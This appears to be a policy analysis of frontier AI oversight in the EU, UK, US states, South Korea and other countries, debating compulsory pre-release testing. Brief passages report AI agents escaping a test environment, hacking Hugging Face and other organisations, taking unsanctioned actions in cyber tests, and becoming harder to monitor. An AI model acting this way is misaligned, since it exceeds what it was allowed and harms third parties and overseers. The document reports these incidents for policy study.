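Before August 2026, the AI Office was in much the same position as the UK institute. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators still depended on companies volunteering. Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos but declined to meet members of the European Parliament about it, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began, it would ensure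 it got access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Christoph had suggested in May that the office begin by questioning every signatory of the Code, so that it would know what normal compliance looked like before a crisis.

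That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

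In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used. The AI Office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. The clearest practical difference from the UK and US is that when a voluntary explanation is inadequate, the AI Office can set a deadline for a further answer and enforce it with a possible fine, while a national institute can only ask again.

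The Commission has since asked for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

It is less certain that the Act covers the incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The doubt probably arises because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. The Code's signatories also promise to manage risks during development. Under a narrow reading of the Act, the Commission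 might be able to fine a company over a released model but not over an accident with one still in development.

The AI Office does not seem to have announced any evaluation, recall or fine under these powers, which isn't very surprising after four months. Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year. In November, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to be ready to go beyond information requests. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

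The AI Office may not have enough people for that. It has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK institute, which has no power to demand anything, has more than twice as many technical staff. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the AI Office. Christoph cites a report that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

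The public doesn't necessarily learn more from a regulator than from a voluntary tester. Confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. When Virkkunen confirmed the August requests, she did not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not published their answers.

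### California: a company's own words as law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets each large developer write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computation, but a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year starting in 2027.

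A large developer has to:

- publish a framework covering thresholds, safeguards, security and outside assessment, review it every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than its release, summarising the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
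- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Bad publicity or an employee's testimony would probably worry such a company more, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

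Two of the earlier disputes look different under these rules. When Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Seoul commitments had no deadline for publishing one, but SB 53 sets one. Google might still have argued that the release was not a deployment, because the law excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The "experimental" label would fit that exception, but offering the model to every free user would not.

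The other case is a dispute over how the wording of OpenAI's framework applies to GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company released a month after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, but California does not seem to have brought a case. A court could settle what an ambiguous framework means, which no institute can do, but a prosecutor might not want the first case under a new law to depend on a badly drafted sentence.

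SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, since the company published the change and its reasons, as the law requires. The main weakness of the Californian approach is that it punishes a company for breaking a strict framework but not for replacing it with a lax one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against promising anything precise. But the EU Code requires a framework to be state of the art, so the AI Office can object to the promise itself.

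### New York, and Washington's attempts to override the states

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish an annual report. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

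A federal law could still override both laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

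Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can displace a state law, so an executive order cannot do it alone. Neither Congress nor the courts seems to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. But companies have to plan for the possibility, and a state attorney general may hesitate to sue one of them if a federal lawsuit could follow.

### South Korea and the institutes that only test or advise

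South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations, to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, demand documents and order a company to stop or correct what it is doing. The order to stop is a more serious threat than the administrative fines, which are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

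The same act provides a legal basis for the country's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute. The safety institute studies and tests AI, while the ministry holds the legal powers. This division is sensible in principle, because testers can stay on good terms with developers while the ministry enforces the rules. But developers may not distinguish between the two bodies if the testers' findings go straight to the ministry.

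The other institutes are closer to the UK's, usually with less money:

- **Japan's** institute tests systems and writes guidance. A separate law from 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no penalties.
- **Singapore's** is at a university, Nanyang Technological University, and works on research and testing methods.
- **Canada's** opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, mainly for research.
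- **France's** coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. It has no regulatory powers of its own, although the AI Act applies in France.
- **India's** links universities and other partners in a research network and does not regulate.

| Body | See a model | Demand records | Publish | Penalise | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | By agreement | No | Yes, but ministers control what it says about access | No | No |
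| US centre | By agreement | No | Yes, but officials reportedly paused reports in June 2026 | No | No |
| EU AI Office, with the Commission | Yes, on certain grounds | Yes | Limited by confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California | No | Fixed reports, or more in an investigation | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
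| New York, from January 2027 | No | Fixed reports, or more in an investigation | Yearly reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| South Korea's science ministry | No routine access | Yes, in an investigation | No routine reports on companies | Up to 30 million won | Can order a company to stop a violation |
| Institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and India | By agreement | No | Their own research | No | No |

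None of these bodies has a clear legal right to test every frontier model before its release. When developers cooperate, the UK institute gets access to models earlier than the AI Office is entitled to, and it has more staff to test them. The AI Office can demand the records that would show whether a company kept its promises. It would learn most by combining those records with the UK institute's test findings, but confidentiality rules limit what it can share with the institute, which has its own agreements to respect.

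### What the international network adds

The institutes also work together in the international network, which Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, the network changed its name and the UK became its coordinator. The new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety, and describes the narrower purpose of improving the science of testing AI. Christoph says the network's members are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation standards.

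The network's joint tests fit that purpose. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up, to see how much small differences in method changed the results. The second covered ten languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in others. In July 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

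These exercises make the institutes' results easier to compare. If testers in Tokyo and London get different scores for the same model, a company can dismiss the less favorable one, so common methods would help anyone trying to enforce a threshold. But the members chose models in order to try out the tests, and did not examine how the developers had decided to release those models.

The network seems never to have reviewed the summit pledges. Even a joint list of the Seoul signatories that have no framework would need the agreement of the US government, whose centre has orders to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. It would probably also need the agreement of members who hope those companies will invest in their countries.

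Even without such a review, the network has a small place in European regulation. When companies that have signed the Code of Practice identify a model's risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or other initiatives that the office endorses for this purpose. The Code gives the network, under its old name, as an example of such an initiative. If the office endorsed the network, signatories would have to consider its warnings about new dangers, and the office could later ask for evidence that they had.

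## Should the UK and the US make testing compulsory?

Neither the UK nor the US requires developers to let a government body test a frontier model before its release. The British government promised legislation in early 2025 but now argues against compulsory testing. Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would let the US government block a dangerous model. The case for compulsion is stronger in the US, because most of the leading developers are based there and cannot easily avoid its laws. Britain's main threat would be to close its market to them. It might get much of the benefit of compulsory testing from narrower duties that give companies less reason to leave.

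People who argue about compulsory testing often have different laws in mind. A law could require developers to hand over a model on request, make them wait for the test results before releasing it, or let officials forbid the release. Objections to letting officials forbid a release may be weak when applied to a law that only gives them access to the model.

### The law Britain promised

In January 2025 the UK government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), from a British technology law society, explains that ministers planned to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. They did not promise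 it a right to demand access to models, so such an act could have made the institute harder to close while leaving developers free to refuse it access.

The rest of the planned bill would have mattered more for the summit pledges. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and move the UK's AI safety institute to arm's length from ministers. Parliament would then have had to decide who would judge whether a company had complied, and probably what "as appropriate" in the pledges meant.

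No such law has followed, and ministers' statements about one have varied. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, also at the hearing, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI, and that the government looked for gaps one kind of harm at a time, as it had with chatbots and online safety.

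By July, Narayan was not ruling out a statutory footing. Narayan (2026) wrote to the MP Liam Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The White House's request to withhold models from the institute became public the next day. In October he went a little further, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The announcement does not mention that many of them had already promised this in Seoul.

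On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

### What the Commons committee found

Less than three weeks before Reynolds spoke, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed British case for legislation so far. The committee's inquiry had opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from the UK institute.

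The committee, which Byrne chairs, calls the institute's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But it finds that cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute sees a new model before launch, that developers disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. The September dispute had just shown how quickly access could fail. Ensuring that someone acts is harder, because better access would not be enough. Before launching Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic received the two institutes' findings that the model's safeguards were weak. It released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

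The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory powers to get access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use before release;
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents;
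7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these overlap with what companies promised in Seoul, such as setting thresholds and assessing models before release. The committee in effect wants the state to make decisions that the pledge left to companies. It writes that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

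Only the second and seventh gaps would require a power over the model itself. Incident reports and whistleblowers could reveal a skipped assessment even if the institute never saw the model, and they may be more useful for checking a pledge than another round of tests.

The committee proposes combining five approaches because each has limits on its own: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that the cooperation it depends on needs protecting. This suggests that any new powers should go to a separate regulator.

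### "Capability, not statute"

Narayan gave the fullest defence of voluntary testing on 8 July 2026, in evidence to the same committee under its earlier name (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that no country outside the United States, to his knowledge, had a statutory right of access to models before deployment, and that the UK was the only country outside the US that could test closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage. He argued that Britain had achieved this through "capability, not statute", so anyone proposing a different mechanism had to show that it would work better.

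Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that a compressed testing period had produced only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had not evaluated these models and offered the committee more detail. When Maynard asked whether Britain could block the release of such models, Narayan agreed that it could not. He added that it could not stop powerful Chinese models either, so the country also had to make itself harder to attack.

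Narayan's comparison with other countries shows that a voluntary arrangement can secure early access. It doesn't show that a legal right would secure less, because by his own account nobody outside the US had obtained access through one. He also called Britain's access "very tenuous" at the hearing. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

Parliament could write a law that applied only when a developer refused to cooperate, so legislation need not be the switch from one mechanism to another that he described. Testers and developers could otherwise carry on as before. The strongest objection is that companies might start treating the legal minimum as all they had to do. That is possible, but a company that already shares internal documents to get help with its safeguards would still want that help.

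The two sides also compare AI with different things. At the February hearing Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain requires approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet, and that regulators mostly check compliance after release. In early December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, compared independent evaluation with safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted such evaluation to become an established requirement before commercial release, including for open-weight models.

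Neither drugs nor the internet is a very good comparison for frontier models. A drug company tests a fixed compound for a stated use, but a developer may update a model every few weeks and sell it for almost any use. Unlike the internet, a frontier model has a single developer who can test it before release.

Reynolds rejected compulsory testing the day after Metreweli's speech. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. His main worry, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), was that Britain might legislate and then lose access to frontier models. He also said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

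"Losing access" could mean two things here. Reynolds seems to have meant that British organisations might be unable to use the products, including to defend themselves. According to a Guardian story that Constantin cites, officials fear that a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American models. A company could withdraw one kind of access without the other, for example by still selling to British customers but giving the institute only what the law required.

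### The Manchester Compact

Ministers hope to avoid this risk by getting other governments to act with them. In 2027 Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety, based on the four principles he set out on 30 November. Business Quarter describes the aim as agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish.

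An international compact would address Reynolds's objection better than any British law could. If the US and China joined, it would include the home governments of most frontier developers, and a company could not escape the rules by leaving one mid-sized market. Independent verification is also the part of the Seoul commitments that most needs strengthening.

A G20 compact would need the agreement of governments that have so far resisted binding rules. The US refused to sign the Paris statement and joined in New Delhi only when the text stressed that everything was voluntary. A compact that all G20 members could accept might be another pledge with no one to check it. The Commons committee seems to want something firmer, since it has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027. Britain could pursue both an international agreement and a domestic law, and its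 ministers might negotiate more convincingly for independent checks if their own law required some.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US government has no comparable jurisdiction problem. Most of the Seoul signatories are based in the US, so a federal law could reach their staff, records and unreleased models directly.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

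| Proposal | Access and evaluation | Power to block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, for dangerous models | Revised proposal |
| **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff | Federal evaluations, with approval required before an advanced model's release | Yes. A company could not release the model without approval | Proposal |
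| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Yes. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act differs most from current practice in what happens when officials are slow or undecided. A developer would have to wait for approval, whereas if officials only had the power to block a model, the developer could presumably go ahead until they used it. The bill is therefore safer if a model is dangerous, but more expensive if the model is harmless. It would also need a regulator with enough staff to answer quickly.

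The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model even though developers would have no binding federal standards to meet. That might suit a fast-moving field, since Congress could easily write a standard that testers would abandon a year later. But the lack of standards would make decisions harder for companies to predict and for officials to defend.

The SAFE AI Act looks the most useful for checking pledges, because evaluators inside a company could learn when the company assessed a model and who approved the release. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so people harmed by a model could seek compensation even if the regulator did nothing. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and the US centre has changed its name twice in less time than that.

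In 2026 the federal government barred foreign users from two Anthropic models for a time, reportedly decided which organisations could use others, and asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. Anyone who distrusts those decisions may object to all three bills, because they would give the same officials a statutory power to block releases. But the government did all this without any of the bills, and a statute could also limit officials by setting out the grounds for blocking a model and letting the company challenge the decision in court.

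President Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement, so the MONITOR Act in particular would need either a substantial change in the White House's position or enough votes to override a veto.

### The voluntary alternative in the US

The administration has so far preferred the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a September 2026 pact in which six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors to check them.

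Although auditors are the obvious people to check this pledge, each one sees one company and answers to it. Anthropic has described the work METR does inside the company as a way to keep the pledge. Nobody seems to be responsible for checking whether all six companies appointed auditors, whether the auditors were competent or whether the companies acted on the results. The safety board that Trump announced could do this, although he did not say that it would. The US centre could also do it, and already has testing agreements with four of the six companies.

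The commitment and the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators in similar positions. The main difference is that a company can choose an auditor it finds agreeable and end the contract later, but could do neither with a government evaluator.

### Can a country bind foreign firms through its market?

Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is right in principle. Countries routinely make foreign manufacturers meet local safety rules, and the large American developers sell in Europe despite the EU's AI Act.

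Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because it has about 70 million people, compared with the EU's roughly 450 million. A company deciding whether to delay a British launch will weigh the lost sales against the cost of the tests. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services. Rules on what a provider must do before releasing a product could therefore affect many industries, including businesses unfamiliar with the institute.

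A British rule would probably delay releases rather than drive developers out of the UK permanently, since a developer that had already built a model would lose revenue by leaving. But delay can also do harm. The Cabinet Office says that in two pilots the government used frontier AI to help find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems. If attackers elsewhere got a new model first, British defenders would be worse off during the delay. This is the most persuasive version of Reynolds's argument, and it is strongest for models that are good at hacking, which are also the ones testers most want to examine.

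A British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would also miss some of the most important cases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations, so the law would not have given the institute access to it before launch. It might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and has no British office to fine.

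The rule would have its greatest effect on an American model meant for general release, as long as the US government did not object. If the US government asked a company to delay British testing, the company would have to refuse one of the two governments, probably the British one. It could then postpone the British launch and blame both governments. A British minister might find that useful in negotiations with Washington, but Britain would give up a lot for that leverage.

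### Would compulsion cost an institute trust and staff?

Developers who feared penalties might share less with testers, just as they might if the institutes published more. A regulator can demand documents, but it can't make engineers mention weaknesses that nobody has written down.

Compulsory testing may reduce companies' candour less than they suggest. Banks talk to examiners who have legal power over them, and Anthropic itself compared its arrangement with METR to bank examination. Compulsion would probably do more damage if testers used informal conversations as evidence in a penalty case, but Parliament or Congress could restrict that use.

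Staffing is a more serious concern. The Commons committee says the institute's work has depended on its access to talent as well as on cooperation. Researchers who could earn far more at a developer may join a government body partly because it lets them study models before anyone else. If developers retaliated by giving the institute only the access the law required, some of the best people might leave. The EU's AI Office has strong powers, but its safety unit is less than half the size of the institute's technical staff, so legal powers don't guarantee expertise. The comparison doesn't show that the powers deter recruits, though, since pay and hiring rules could also explain the difference.

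Close cooperation with developers can also compromise an institute's independence. In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah, who signed the letter, called this a clear conflict of interest. The case isn't evidence against anyone at the institute, but staff who may later want a job with a developer could be reluctant to accuse it of breaking a promise, whether the institute's access is voluntary or compulsory.

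Compulsory testing would also create much more work. Metreweli put the institute's funding at £80 million a year, compared with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. A legal duty would have to cover companies that the institute rarely deals with now, or competitors would complain of unfair treatment.

Lawmakers would also have to define what the institute tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether a requirement would apply to the model alone or to an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. In the institute's cyber tests of late July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Agents using Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Tests of the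 model alone could have missed this behaviour.

After those incidents, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for weeks. If the law had required such tests before every release, a problem at the testing body would have held up companies' models. A workable law would need a deadline after which a company could release its model, at least when the delay wasn't the company's fault.

### One body or two?

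If the regulator were separate from the institute, as it is in South Korea, the institute's staff could tell a company about a weak safeguard without also having to decide whether to fine the company. The regulator could pursue a company over a missing risk assessment without worrying about losing access to its next model.

A new regulator might be separate from the institute mainly in name. It would have few people able to judge a frontier model and would soon ask the institute for help. Developers would then assume that anything they told the institute could reach the regulator. The officials who fear for the institute's access expect a new regulator to cause trouble even if it is a separate body.

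Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the regulator its own right to demand records and limiting what the institute must pass on. For example, the institute might have to report a test that showed an immediate danger, but not every weakness that a company was already fixing. The regulator could then investigate a broken promise using the company's dated documents. This would work better for checking pledges than for judging whether a model was dangerous, which would require the institute's technical findings.

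A new regulator would also join an already confusing system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. It also says developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A small regulator for the most advanced models could at least deal directly with the companies that build them.

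In the US, all three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already contains the testing centre. The two could share expertise more easily, but their roles would be harder to keep separate. The centre also has orders to defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad, and staff who had to both promote and regulate an industry would face conflicting instructions.

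An arm's-length institute, like the one in the British bill reported in 2025, would give testers more freedom from ministers, which matters when a finding embarrasses a friendly government. A separate regulator spares testers from having to punish the companies they test, but a minister could still tell them what to publish.

### Would narrower duties be enough?

Britain could start by requiring companies to disclose when they refuse access for testing. A company selling a frontier model in the UK would have to state whether it had offered the model to the institute before release, on what date, and whether the testers had received the version that went on sale. It could still refuse access, but the public would no longer have to rely on newspapers to find out. Complying would cost almost nothing, so a threat to leave the market over it would be hard to believe. If a foreign government had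 asked the company to delay access, the company could say so, unless its home country's law prevented it.

Such a duty would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch, for the same reason that a market rule would not have. The duty also depends on customers, investors or legislators caring about a refusal.

The government could apply some pressure as a customer by buying frontier models only from developers that give the institute early access and show that they follow their own safety frameworks. Ministers could probably do much of this without a new act, and a company that didn't comply could lose a contract. Narayan has already talked about using the state's buying power elsewhere in the industry. He told MPs in February that the government would promise to buy novel British chips as their developers solved technical problems.

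The government wants the models badly, which makes the condition less credible. It has just announced that it will use more frontier AI to defend its own systems, and a developer could reasonably doubt that it would give up the best available tool over a missed test. The condition would be more credible if it allowed an exception for urgent security needs and required ministers to publish each use of that exception.

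Ministers are already considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The measures announced in October include looking at how companies could identify and report them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The bill is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and ministers still have to work out the details. A duty under the bill might cover an AI agent that disrupts a British hospital but miss one that escapes from a test at an American developer, as happened when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. To be useful for checking pledges, the duty would have to fall on developers and cover accidents during training and testing.

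Together, these measures would provide much of the monitoring, because they would show which companies had refused a test and when, and would reveal some failures that companies now keep private. They could not stop a dangerous release or force a company to hand over its model. Anyone who thinks a frontier model could soon cause a catastrophe will find a disclosure rule inadequate, and has good reason to push for a power to block releases, starting in the US, where the government could enforce it before a company released its model.
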